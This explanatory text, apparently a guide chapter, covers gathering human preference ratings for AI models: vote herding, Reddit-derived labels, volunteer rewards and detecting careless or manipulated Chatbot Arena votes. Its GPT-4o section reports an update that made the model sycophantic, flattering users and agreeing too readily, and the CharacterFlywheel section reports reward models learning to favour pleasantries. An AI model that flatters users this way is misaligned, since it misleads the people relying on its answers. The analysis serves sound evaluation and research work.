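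A volunteer project can avoid most of this influence by asking for each person's judgment before showing anyone else's. The 2019 Stack Exchange study recommends hiding votes and badges until a person has voted, but it warns that voters may then rely on other clues, such as an author's reputation outside the site. The form should therefore also hide the author's name.

Comparisons of hidden and visible ratings also suggest that seeing earlier ratings affects how people rate, but they are weaker evidence than the randomised experiments. Glenski and Weninger describe work by Wu and Huberman on two online platforms, one of which showed earlier ratings while the other hid them until the user had voted. Where people could see the ratings, opinions tended to become either neutral or strongly one-sided. Aral describes another study, in which 66 students rated a music CD without seeing earlier ratings.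 Most of their scores fell in the middle of the scale, while five-star ratings dominated for the same CD on Amazon. Amazon's customers had often chosen to buy what they rated, so the difference may not come from visibility alone.

If a page hides the score but still sorts by it, the top position reveals which answer is winning. Random order removes that clue. Lerman and Hogg, whose experiment Glenski and Weninger summarise, found that random order gave the least biased ratings but could bore readers by showing them a lot of uninteresting material. A project can avoid this conflict by showing volunteers the answers in random order on a separate rating page and sorting the public page by their ratings.

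Reddit adopted a partial solution in 2013, when it let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a fixed period. This suits a discussion site, which needs to sort comments as they arrive. A project that collects training labels doesn't need to do that, so it can hide the counts from all raters until they vote. It can then show the totals to curious raters, provided it keeps each rater's first vote and stores any later change separately.

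Chatbot Arena voters have no earlier votes to follow, because each judges answers to a private question, but they could still favour a famous model. The site therefore hides the models' names until after the vote. Users can still learn a name by asking the model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations containing words such as "GPT", "Claude", "OpenAI" or "Anthropic". This filter won't catch voters who recognise a model's style, which they can deliberately use to manipulate the ranking.

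### Turning Reddit votes into training labels

Websites already hold far more votes than most volunteer projects could collect. Researchers at Stanford used Reddit votes to build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 communities on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. Reddit users wrote and voted on the comments without intending to train a model. Developers can use the pairs to train reward models, but none of the comments were written by a language model.

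A score on Reddit is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. Scores from different communities are not comparable because a larger audience produces higher scores. A cooking tip with 40 points in a busy community may have pleased a smaller share of its readers than one with 15 points in a quiet community. SHP therefore pairs only comments under the same post.

Posting time distorts scores even among comments on the same post, because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. Suppose one comment appears at 9 a.m. and reaches 40 points, and another appears at noon and reaches 55. The dataset records the noon comment as preferred, since it got a higher score in less time. If the noon comment had reached only 30 points, SHP would leave out the pair, because the morning comment might have scored higher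 only because it had more time to collect votes.

One line in the dataset's documentation reverses this rule and says the preferred comment came first, but the opening explanation and the description of the data fields both say it came later.

The time rule makes the labels more credible, but it doesn't equalise the two comments' audiences. If most readers arrived in the afternoon, the morning comment's three-hour start gained it few extra readers. An early upvote might then have lifted the noon comment to the top of the page, where many more people saw it, so the label would partly reflect the luck of getting that early vote.

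SHP also requires each comment to have at least 2 points and each post at least 10, and it excludes edited posts and comments by moderators. It takes at most 50 comments from any post. Even 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs, so without this limit a few busy discussions could dominate the data.

The dataset's creators suggest that training on clearer preferences may help. They trained one model only on cooking pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. It predicted preferences better on test pairs whose scores differed by a factor of less than 3.5. But the ratio is a weak guide when scores are low. Scores of 4 and 2 have a higher ratio than scores of 400 and 300, but they differ by only two votes instead of a hundred. A developer should require a minimum difference as well as a minimum ratio.

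SHP's documentation acknowledges that Reddit shows scores to voters, cites the 2013 experiment and warns that independent votes might have produced different labels. It also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. SteamSHP-XL, a model trained partly on this data, picks the preferred comment in 72.8% of test pairs. That figure measures how well the model predicts Reddit's scores, including any effect of herding on them.

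### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

SHP's voters were judging answers for a public audience, whereas ChatGPT users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers to their own questions and may like an answer because it agrees with them. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, because it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

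OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. To reduce the harm quickly, they changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

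OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

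The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It did not measure how much the votes contributed, so the episode is evidence that they played a part, but not that they were the only cause.

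Adding a signal from users' votes, even a useful one, can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 7, while the vote signal scores them 5 and 9. If votes count for 30% of the total, the candid answer gets 7.1 and the flattering one 7.6, so training now favours the flattering answer. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal.

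OpenAI's checks before release had missed the fault. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Such trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so they were likely to miss the same problems as the training signal. Some expert testers, who were experienced in designing the model's behaviour, had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

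OpenAI said it would treat faults in a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the measured results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early trial and announce even subtle changes. It also promised to revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on users' votes.

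### How noisy users' feedback is

Most users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 6% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives 18 positive votes and 6 negative ones, and the other 976 users don't vote. The votes are 75% positive, although 90% of users are satisfied.

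Votes can still predict what users will do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a "Love" reaction, a one-click sign of strong approval. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). This result concerns what users like and doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The paper warns that, used alone, the reward model would give too much weight to a positive tone, and recommends combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

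*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in public use, explains in more detail how such votes can mislead training. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the chatbot's earlier clarifying question, so the reward model learned to score long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to give pleasantries high scores. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

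The share of positive votes also differed greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and making images. If one task receives 90% positive votes and another 60%, a model can predict votes fairly well by recognising the task, without judging the answer. Comparing votes only within the same task reduces this problem, much as SHP compares comments only under the same post.

In a small study, the chatbot's developers found that predicted thumbs-ups ranked versions of the chatbot in much the same order as their main preference model did. They decided against using the predictions as a direct reward, partly because an experiment had failed. Instead, they use the predictions to help rank candidate answers when choosing which to train on. Training directly on a score pushes the model towards whatever raises it, including the score's errors, so a signal that is good enough for comparing existing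 answers can still fail as a direct reward.

Written reactions carry more detail than upvotes and downvotes, but using them doesn't always improve a model's performance. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people wrote to chatbots after receiving an answer, such as a request to clarify it. Using the content of this feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved a model's performance on the short questions in MTBench but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that such feedback is worth keeping because language models can't supply the same information themselves.

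*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which examines a small language model that learns from its users, recommends trusting users' verdicts only when they can check the result. Someone who runs a piece of code can report whether it worked, but a patient who gives medical advice a thumbs-up may know only that it was reassuring. The paper also advises developers to ignore unclear reactions instead of guessing, because a polite "thanks" can come from a person who has given up, and to add verified outcomes where possible. For the longer term, it suggests learning from what people do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, although these signals arrive late and have their own biases.

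## Rewarding volunteers with points, badges and leaderboards

Projects that can't pay their volunteers often thank them publicly with points, badges and leaderboards. Points track how much a volunteer has done, badges mark goals they have reached, and leaderboards rank volunteers against one another. This recognition could lead volunteers to give more ratings, stay with the project longer or rate more accurately.

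An organiser needs different evidence for each effect. A weekly count of ratings is enough to measure volume. Measuring participation requires checking how many volunteers are still active after a month or a year. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the ratings with established answers, or at least getting a second judgment from people who don't know which ratings earned a reward.

A reward can increase the number of ratings while making them less accurate. Suppose 100 volunteers give 10 ratings each and are right 85% of the time. After a leaderboard is added, they give 20 each, but they hurry and are right only 75% of the time. The total doubles from 1,000 ratings to 2,000, but wrong ratings rise from 150 to 500. An organiser who tracks only the number of ratings would miss the drop in accuracy.

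### OpenAssistant's points

OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for completing tasks, with more for tasks that took more effort. For example, writing a reply as the assistant earned more than writing an opening prompt. Points determined volunteers' places on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. They also raised a volunteer's level, a sign of long service. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that high levels could eventually bring perks, such as priority access to the more engaging tasks.

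Volunteers received a large part of their points for a reply only after other people had judged it. They could earn many more points if others accepted the reply as genuine and ranked it highly, and could lose points if others labelled it as spam. This makes submitting a batch of careless replies less rewarding, but it also makes the score depend on a few people's opinions. In the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, each reply needed three reviews and three rankings.

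Under the same settings, a message received at most two replies, so an average reply had about an even chance of coming first. One first place is therefore weak evidence of skill. Over 50 replies, an average writer would come first about 25 times and would have only a 0.3% chance of coming first 35 times or more.

Most of these delayed points went to people who wrote replies. The leaderboard's data fields give a better idea of what the project recorded about its raters. They are listed in *Get Leaderboard*, a page of programmer documentation from LAION, the organisation that hosted OpenAssistant's code.

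| Activity | What the leaderboard of volunteers counted | Signs of quality it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompts | Prompts written | Prompts accepted |
| Replies | Replies written, as the assistant or as the person asking | Replies accepted; replies ranked first, second and third |
| Labels | Simple and full sets of labels | None |
| Rankings | All rankings | "Good" rankings |
| Attendance | Length of the current streak in days; date last active | None |

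The leaderboard did not measure the quality of labels. A volunteer who labelled 500 messages at random would have had the same label count as one who read all 500. The leaderboard counted "good" rankings separately, but the documentation does not define "good". The term may have meant the rankings closest to those of other volunteers. Rewarding agreement encourages care when most people are right, but it penalises a volunteer who notices an error that everyone else missed.

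The documentation doesn't state how many points each action earned, so a high count in one field may have mattered little to a volunteer's position on the leaderboard. Streaks reward people for coming back every day. They could help a project keep its volunteers, but someone can maintain a streak with one careless rating a day.

Kilcher and colleagues describe points and leaderboards as one of the main pillars of their quality control, alongside review by moderators, and say that their approach "maximizes the quality of contributions". They don't report testing the scheme's effect. About 59% of survey respondents agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality, but there was no survey from before the points were introduced to compare this with.

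Growth in the number of contributors would also be weak evidence that the points worked, because Kilcher and colleagues link surges of new contributors to YouTube videos about the project. There was still a large surplus of opening prompts despite the extra points for replies, although it might have been even larger without them.

OpenAssistant's page for writing replies also had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages. Volunteers were not supposed to rank replies by length, so the extra words might not have earned the writer more points.

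### Aya's points and the Aya Score

Aya comes closer to a before-and-after test, because its organisers changed how they scored contributors about halfway through the project. At first, contributors earned two points for writing a new prompt and answer. They earned up to three for revising an existing pair, with one point each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer.

Under the guidelines, contributors were supposed to approve a good pair without editing it. They earned one point for doing so and three for changing both parts, which gave them a reason to make unnecessary edits. They also earned more points for a full revision than for a new example, even though a new example probably takes longer to write.

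Contributors could see daily, weekly and overall leaderboards and filter them by language. A Discord bot listed the ten contributors with the most points each day. People who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing, and the dataset's documentation acknowledged the most active contributors.

Singh and colleagues report that the organisers couldn't send gifts of clothing to volunteers in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated US$294. A project with volunteers in many countries would do better to choose a reward that everyone can receive, such as an emailed certificate.

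Contributors with high counts could also have misunderstood the task. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that used an extract from a text as the prompt and the next part as the answer, without phrasing the prompt as a request. Singh and colleagues suggest that adding an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text:" would have made these prompts more suitable.

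If all 3,684 contributions were new examples, they would have earned this person 7,368 points under the original rule. The person was clearly motivated, and a larger reward would have produced more examples with the same problem. A comment on the first few examples could have corrected it.

The organisers introduced the Aya Score to encourage quality as well as quantity. It uses the average ratings that other contributors gave a person's work, but the full formula also includes how much work the person did:

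Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs the person revised, and C is the number of new examples they wrote. Q is the average rating others gave the revisions, from 1 for "much worse" than the original to 5 for "much better". T is the number of those new examples that others rated, and T₊ is the number that received a thumbs-up. If others rated the revisions no better or worse than the originals on average, Q is 3 and the revisions add nothing to the score.

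Contributors can still make up for lower quality by doing more. Suppose one person revises 100 pairs with an average rating of 4.5 and writes 100 new examples with 90% approval. Their score is 1.5 × 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 240. Another person revises 1,000 pairs with an average rating of 3.3 and writes 400 new examples with 60% approval. Their score is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 400 = 540.

The original rule gave volunteers a point for rating a pair. The Aya Score doesn't count how many ratings a person gives or how accurate they are. A rating affects only the score of the person who receives it, so careful reviewers gain no leaderboard points for their reviews.

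Reviewers could see who had made each revision and were competing with others working in the same language, so they might have been generous to friends or harsh to rivals. Some languages also had very few reviewers. Sindhi had only one active contributor, so no one else could rate that person's examples. In 12 languages, the five most active people had contributed every example.

### What changed after the Aya Score

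Contributors wrote and revised more examples after the organisers introduced the Aya Score, and the answers became noticeably longer. The Score may have increased the volume, but other changes could have contributed. Aya at first required a Discord account, and later allowing people to register with Google brought a jump in registrations from several new countries. If this happened around the same time as the Score, new contributors could account for part of the increase. The organisers also ran regular challenges and group sprints, which could have produced bursts of activity.

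There is less evidence about how long people stayed. Contributors were active on an average of five days, usually soon after joining, while a smaller group stayed active for much longer. Singh and colleagues don't compare how long people stayed before and after the Score was introduced.

The longer answers are weak evidence of better quality. Across the project, the combined length of a prompt and its answer correlated with approval rate at 0.27, so a linear relationship would explain only about 7% of the variation in approval.

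The guidelines also told contributors to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and listed full sentences and a reasonable length among the signs of a good example. Reviewers who followed these instructions would approve longer answers more often, even when the extra text did not make them more accurate.

For example, one Portuguese prompt in the dataset asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. "Salvador" would be a correct answer, but the answer in the dataset adds when the city was founded, that it was Brazil's first capital and that it is known for its colonial architecture. The longer answer gives a model more natural text to learn from, but it also gives the writer more chances to make a mistake, and someone who only wanted the name has more to read.

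A control group would have made it easier to identify the Score's effect. Suppose the organisers had shown the Score to a random half of the contributors, and output had risen by 40% in that group and 30% in the other. Both groups would have had the same publicity, sprints and website changes, so only about 10 percentage points of the first group's increase could reasonably be attributed to the Score.

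The organisers could have tested quality by mixing answers from before and after the Score was introduced, hiding their dates and authors, and asking the same reviewers to check them for accuracy. Singh and colleagues report no such test. They report an average approval rate of about 81% for Aya's original examples and 50% for examples from xP3, an existing dataset. This compares data sources, so it doesn't show whether the Score affected quality.

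### Badges on Stack Overflow

The programming site Stack Overflow has long awarded badges to its unpaid users for activities such as voting on and editing other people's posts. Evidence from the site therefore concerns volunteers, but not ratings of language models.

A 2013 study by Anderson and colleagues found that users voted more as they approached the number of votes needed for a badge and less once they had it, a pattern researchers call "steering". In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020) examined whether steering applied equally to everyone. They studied edits made between September 2008 and May 2019 by about 14,000 people who had earned the silver editing badge, which requires 80 edits. They sorted people by how many days a week they usually edited and how many edits they made on an active day.

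| Activity group | Share of people with the silver editing badge | Editing around the time they earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | A small rise, then a return to the earlier level |
| Medium | 17% | A small rise, then a level slightly above the earlier one |
| High | 5% | A sharp rise that lasted for several weeks after the badge |

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers grouped the editors. They appear to have used each person's whole editing record, including edits made after the badge, so someone who kept editing heavily after earning it was more likely to be in the high-activity group.

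Voting is closer to what a volunteer rater does. High-activity users almost doubled their daily votes as they approached the silver voting badge, which requires 300 votes. Other users' voting changed much less and returned to its usual level.

People can also slow down after earning a badge. Most users who eventually earned the gold editing badge, awarded for 500 edits, had maintained or increased their activity after earning silver. After earning gold, with no higher badge to aim for, most of them did less. Yanovsky and colleagues suggest requiring fewer edits for a badge and reducing the gap between silver and gold. They also describe a study of an online course in which several small badges, spread through the course, could work better than one large one.

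Users tended to collect the easier badges first. 65,822 users had the silver badge for voting but no silver or gold badge for editing, while only 1,992 had the silver badge for editing but no silver or gold badge for voting. A rating project should expect a similar preference if one badge requires quick votes and another requires written explanations. It could set a much lower target for explanations or give badges only for the work it needs most.

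Activity can peak on the day someone earns a badge even if they don't care about badges. Suppose a user makes 20 edits on one day in ten and one edit on each of the others, or 29 edits in ten days. Since 20 of the 29 edits fall on the busy day, there is about a 69% chance that the edit that earns the badge will too. The user will make about 14 edits on the day of the badge on average, compared with 2.9 a day overall, without changing their behaviour.

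*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) describes "phantom steering", a statistical effect that makes indifferent users appear to respond to badges. Its model of activity by thousands of Stack Overflow users suggests that about 20% respond to badges, and that most of the others are indifferent to them but still contribute a substantial amount. A user survey in the paper supports these results.

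Yanovsky and colleagues tested whether the peak in activity was real by aligning users' records to false targets for the gold voting badge, which requires 600 votes. When they used the 610th vote, the peak was much lower, and activity began to fall well before that vote. They concluded that users had slowed down after reaching the real target. This is evidence that some people respond to badges, though most may ignore them.

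Both studies measured how much people did, not how well they did it. A user earns the same silver badge for casting 300 careful votes as for clicking on 300 posts without reading them.

### Awards on Wikipedia and a leaderboard in a physics game

Random assignment avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting Stack Overflow's records. On Wikipedia, unpaid editors thank each other with awards called barnstars. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt gave barnstars to a random selection of the most productive 1% of editors. The recipients were 60% more productive than similar editors who had not received an award from the researchers.

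Their later experiment, *No praise without effort* (2014), included less active editors. The awards increased output only among already highly active editors, and less active recipients were less likely to stay. A volunteer project that gives everyone the same award may therefore get more work from its most active members but do little for occasional contributors.

Gallus had more encouraging results with newcomers in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), where she randomly assigned awards to new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. The awards made them more likely to continue editing, and the effect lasted for a year. An award may reassure newcomers that their work is welcome, which people who have edited occasionally for years may not need. The experiments show that symbolic awards can increase volume or participation, but not that they make the edits more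 accurate.

*Leaderboard effects on player performance in a citizen science game* (Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) measured how well people played Quantum Moves, a game in which members of the public tried to solve problems in quantum physics. The leaderboard broke down after a launch in 2016, so some new players had none. Players who joined later saw an all-time top five and, after that, a leaderboard that showed their own position.

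The players without a leaderboard did better than those who saw their own position and, in some cases, than those who saw the top five. The researchers had not assigned players at random, and the earliest arrivals may have been more interested in physics. Still, organisers have reason to test a volunteer leaderboard before assuming that competition improves the work.

None of these experiments involved ratings of model outputs, and neither OpenAssistant nor Aya reported assigning rewards at random. A rating project could test badges by showing them to a random half of its new volunteers and comparing the two halves on number of ratings, share of volunteers still active after a month, and accuracy on known-answer items.

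Such a test doesn't have to be very large. Suppose there are 200 volunteers in each group and each rates 20 known-answer items. If their true accuracies average about 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 2.6 points. The test could detect a drop of five points but would probably miss a drop of one. The organiser should include people who leave early wherever possible, because badges may affect who stays.

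### Rewards for accuracy on hidden known-answer items

An organiser can base rewards on accuracy. Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*. Users of a free phone app called DiagnosUs drew lines over B-lines in lung ultrasound images. B-lines are marks that can indicate congestion in the lungs.

These users were competing for cash, so they were not unpaid volunteers in the same sense as Aya's contributors. Each of the two contests offered a total of $100 to the top participants who had labelled at least 75 images. But users weren't paid for each image, and many people use the app partly to learn about medicine.

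About one in three images had a known answer, which the researchers had produced by combining labels from five experts in lung ultrasound. Participants couldn't tell beforehand which images these were, so they had a reason to label every image carefully. After each known-answer image, the app showed them the correct lines and their score, which also determined their position on the leaderboard.

The score ran from 0 to 1 and depended on the number of lines and their positions. To avoid discouraging people, the researchers gave partial credit in the contest for lines that were further from the correct position than they allowed in their own analysis.

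In 60 hours, 214 people submitted 21,154 labelled images. For each of 200 other images, the researchers then combined the labels from the five people with the best recent scores on known-answer items. On average, the combined labels scored 0.755 against the experts' reference labels, while an individual expert scored 0.643. The combined labels also gave more accurate line counts, with a mean squared error of 0.239 compared with 0.308.

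This result shows that the whole process can match or exceed an individual expert, but not that a typical participant can. The researchers used only 1,000 of the 13,939 labels that participants submitted for the 200 images, and those 1,000 came from 46 people. Combining labels also removes some individual mistakes, so the combined labels of five experts would probably be better than a single expert's too.

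Participants' scores generally rose as they labelled more images and came close to the average for an individual expert. They may have learned from the corrections. But people with low scores may also have given up sooner, which would raise the average among those who remained.

Jin and colleagues had no comparison group without cash prizes or corrections, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from the prizes, the feedback, selecting the best labels or combining five people's work. Three of the authors worked for the company that makes the app, one as its chief executive, so an independent replication would be useful.

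A volunteer project could use the same method with points instead of money. It suits questions with established answers, such as whether a reply gives the right date or is in the wrong language, but volunteers choosing between two good poems would earn points by guessing which one the organiser prefers.

The project also has to decide how many known-answer items to include, since rating them adds no new labels to the dataset. If one item in three has a known answer, the organiser can assess a volunteer on 20 such items after 60 ratings, but a third of the volunteer's ratings add no new labels. Including only one in ten reduces that loss, but the volunteer then needs 200 ratings to reach 20 known-answer items. A sensible compromise is to give new volunteers more known-answer items, which also provides early corrections, and reduce the share later.

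### Two points rules compared

Suppose volunteers have to say whether each model answer contains a false claim. They can answer yes or no, or skip the item. One item in ten has a known answer, and volunteers don't know which. The organiser is considering two rules:

- **Points for volume:** one point for every rating.
- **Points for accuracy:** one point for every correct rating of a known-answer item and a loss of three points for every wrong one. Other ratings and skipped items don't affect the score.

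Ana gives 200 ratings and is right 90% of the time. Ben gives 1,000 ratings and is right 60% of the time. If their accuracy on the known-answer items matches their accuracy overall, they receive these scores:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ratings | 20 | 400 |
| Known-answer items | 18 right, 2 wrong | 60 right, 40 wrong |
| Points for volume | 200 | 1,000 |
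| Points for accuracy | 18 − (2 × 3) = 12 | 60 − (40 × 3) = −60 |

Awarding points for volume puts Ben far ahead, although he has given 20 times as many wrong ratings as Ana. Awarding points for accuracy puts Ana ahead and still gives her a reason to continue, because another 200 ratings of the same quality would double her score to 24.

If the penalty for a wrong rating were only one point, Ben would have 20 points and Ana 16, so he could still win by rating more outputs. When a correct rating earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, a volunteer gains points on average only if their accuracy is above L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

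The larger penalty also gives volunteers a reason to skip an item instead of guessing. A guess that is right half the time loses an average of one point on a known-answer item (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3), while skipping loses no points. A volunteer who is 95% sure gains an average of 0.8 points by answering.

With only 20 known-answer items, someone with Ana's accuracy has about a 1% chance of finishing below zero through bad luck. The organiser could show negative totals as zero on the public leaderboard and privately send Ben the known-answer items he got wrong, with an explanation of each.

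## Finding careless and manipulated ratings

The penalty that put Ana ahead of Ben works only if the organiser has known-answer items. Chatbot Arena can't mix them in because its users ask their own questions. Most users also vote too rarely to build up a record. The organisers therefore have to look for bad ratings in the pattern of votes, and a suspicious pattern often has an innocent explanation.

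### Careless, arbitrary and manipulated votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sort poor votes on open websites by their cause. An "apathetic" vote comes from someone who has no reason to take care and may click at random. An "arbitrary" vote is an honest choice between answers that people can't rank consistently, often because the question is a matter of taste. An "adversarial" vote is meant to raise a particular model's position, regardless of how good its answer was.

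Careless votes look the same in the data as arbitrary votes, which careful voters cast when neither answer is better. If careful voters split evenly between two equally good answers, any two of them agree 50% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin also agrees with a careful voter 50% of the time, so agreement rates can't distinguish careless voters from careful ones in this case.

Coin-tossing is easier to detect in comparisons where one answer is clearly better. If 90% of careful voters prefer the same answer, two careful voters agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a coin-tosser agrees with each of them half the time. Over 20 such comparisons, a careful voter has a 99% chance of siding with the majority at least 15 times, compared with 2% for a coin-tosser.

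An organiser may be able to identify a careless voter even when no single vote looks suspicious. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings implied by different users' votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. But this works only for people who vote often.

Careful raters can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer-science undergraduates who were keen on language research, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities including reasoning and writing style. Their Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the quality and the pair of models, so they sometimes agreed less than expected by chance. An organiser who removed everyone with low agreement on such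 questions would lose conscientious volunteers.

Zhao and colleagues also argue against treating arbitrary votes as noise. An even split between two models suggests that they are about equally good for those questions. Deleting these votes would make the models look further apart than users found them.

### How careless votes can change a ranking

To estimate the damage from careless voting, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking, and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

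| Model | Original position | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, which suggests that chance decided much of the movement. The paper gives only one ranking for each percentage, so it is unclear how far the models would have moved with a different set of random votes.

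If one model wins 55% of careful votes against another, replacing a tenth of the votes with coin tosses lowers its expected share to 54.5%. Its lead over an even split is then 10% smaller, and chance can more easily reverse it. An organiser would need about 23% more votes (1 / 0.9² ≈ 1.23) to measure the smaller lead with the same confidence.

The three models together appeared in fewer than 5,500 comparisons, less than 10% of the total, so they had few votes to offset the noise. Rankings based on so few votes can be sensitive to even a handful of honest votes. A model with tens of thousands of votes should move less in the rankings, unless its rivals are almost equally strong.

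The real share of careless votes on Chatbot Arena is unknown. Zhao and colleagues found no research on how ordinary users of such sites behave, so 10% is an assumption. The original votes must also have included some careless ones, which the simulation treats as correct.

### Chatbot Arena's test for unusual voters

Chiang and colleagues describe a statistical test that compares each voter with earlier voters on the same pairs of models. It identifies voters by their internet (IP) addresses, so people who share a connection can count as one voter. It works as follows:

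1. **Give each vote a p-value.** Each pair of models has a fixed order in the data. A vote counts as 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The p-value is (1 + k) / (n + 1), where n is the number of earlier votes on that pair and k is the number that were at least as high as the new vote. If 9 of 99 earlier votes went to the second model, a new vote for it gets p = (1 + 9) / (99 + 1) = 0.1.
2. **Combine the p-values.** After j votes, the voter's total is M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j). Unusual votes have small p-values and add more to M.
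3. **Compare M with a threshold.** The threshold comes from a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which describes M when the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The organiser chooses α, the intended limit on the chance of flagging an ordinary voter.
4. **Repeat the check.** The software makes five checks at random points in the voter's first 100 votes, so that a cheat can't prepare for them. Five checks give more chances for a false alarm, so each one uses α / 5.

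Suppose a voter's first five votes all have p = 0.1. Each vote adds −2 ln 0.1 = 4.6 to M, so M reaches 23.0. With α = 0.1 and five checks, the threshold for five votes is 21.2, so the test flags the voter if one of the checks comes right after the fifth vote. After three such votes, M would be 13.8, below the threshold of 15.0.

The formula counts unusual votes in only one direction. A vote for the first model is coded as 0, and every earlier vote is at least 0, so a vote for the first model always has p = 1 and adds nothing to M, even if nearly everyone else chose the second.

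This makes random voting hard to detect. A voter might toss a coin on pairs where earlier voters split 90% to 10%, with the more popular model listed first in half of them. Half of this voter's votes would add nothing to M, a quarter would add 0.2 and a quarter would add 4.6, for an average of 1.2 per vote. After 50 votes, M would be about 60, far below the threshold of 131. The test is more likely to catch someone with a long run of votes for unpopular models listed second.

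Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked out 25 unusual users by hand, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times or entered garbled text. They also drew 25 normal users at random from people with at least 50 votes and checked that their prompts looked ordinary. At α = 0.1, the results were as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

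The test therefore caught 13 of the 25 unusual users, or 52%. The paper reports "90% true positive", but this describes the share of flagged users who were unusual (13 of 14, or 93%). A true positive rate normally means the share of unusual users caught. Similarly, the paper's true negative rate of 60–70% matches the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). By the usual definition, the rate would be 96%, because the test passed 24 of the 25 normal users. According to Chiang and colleagues, the unusual users it missed did not always behave abnormally.

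Half the users in the trial were unusual, probably a far larger share than on the live site. If only 50 of 1,000 voters were unusual, the test would, at the same rates, flag 26 of them and 38 normal voters, so most flagged voters would be normal. The false-alarm rate is also a very rough estimate because it is based on one false alarm among 25 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%.

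The researchers also chose the unusual users by their prompts, although the test examines votes. A person who types "hi" 100 times to see how different models greet people may still vote honestly. Someone who knows a subject well may vote against the crowd because the crowd missed an error. A flag is therefore a poor reason to ban a voter automatically, though it does justify looking at the voter's history.

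### Known-answer items, repeated items and time

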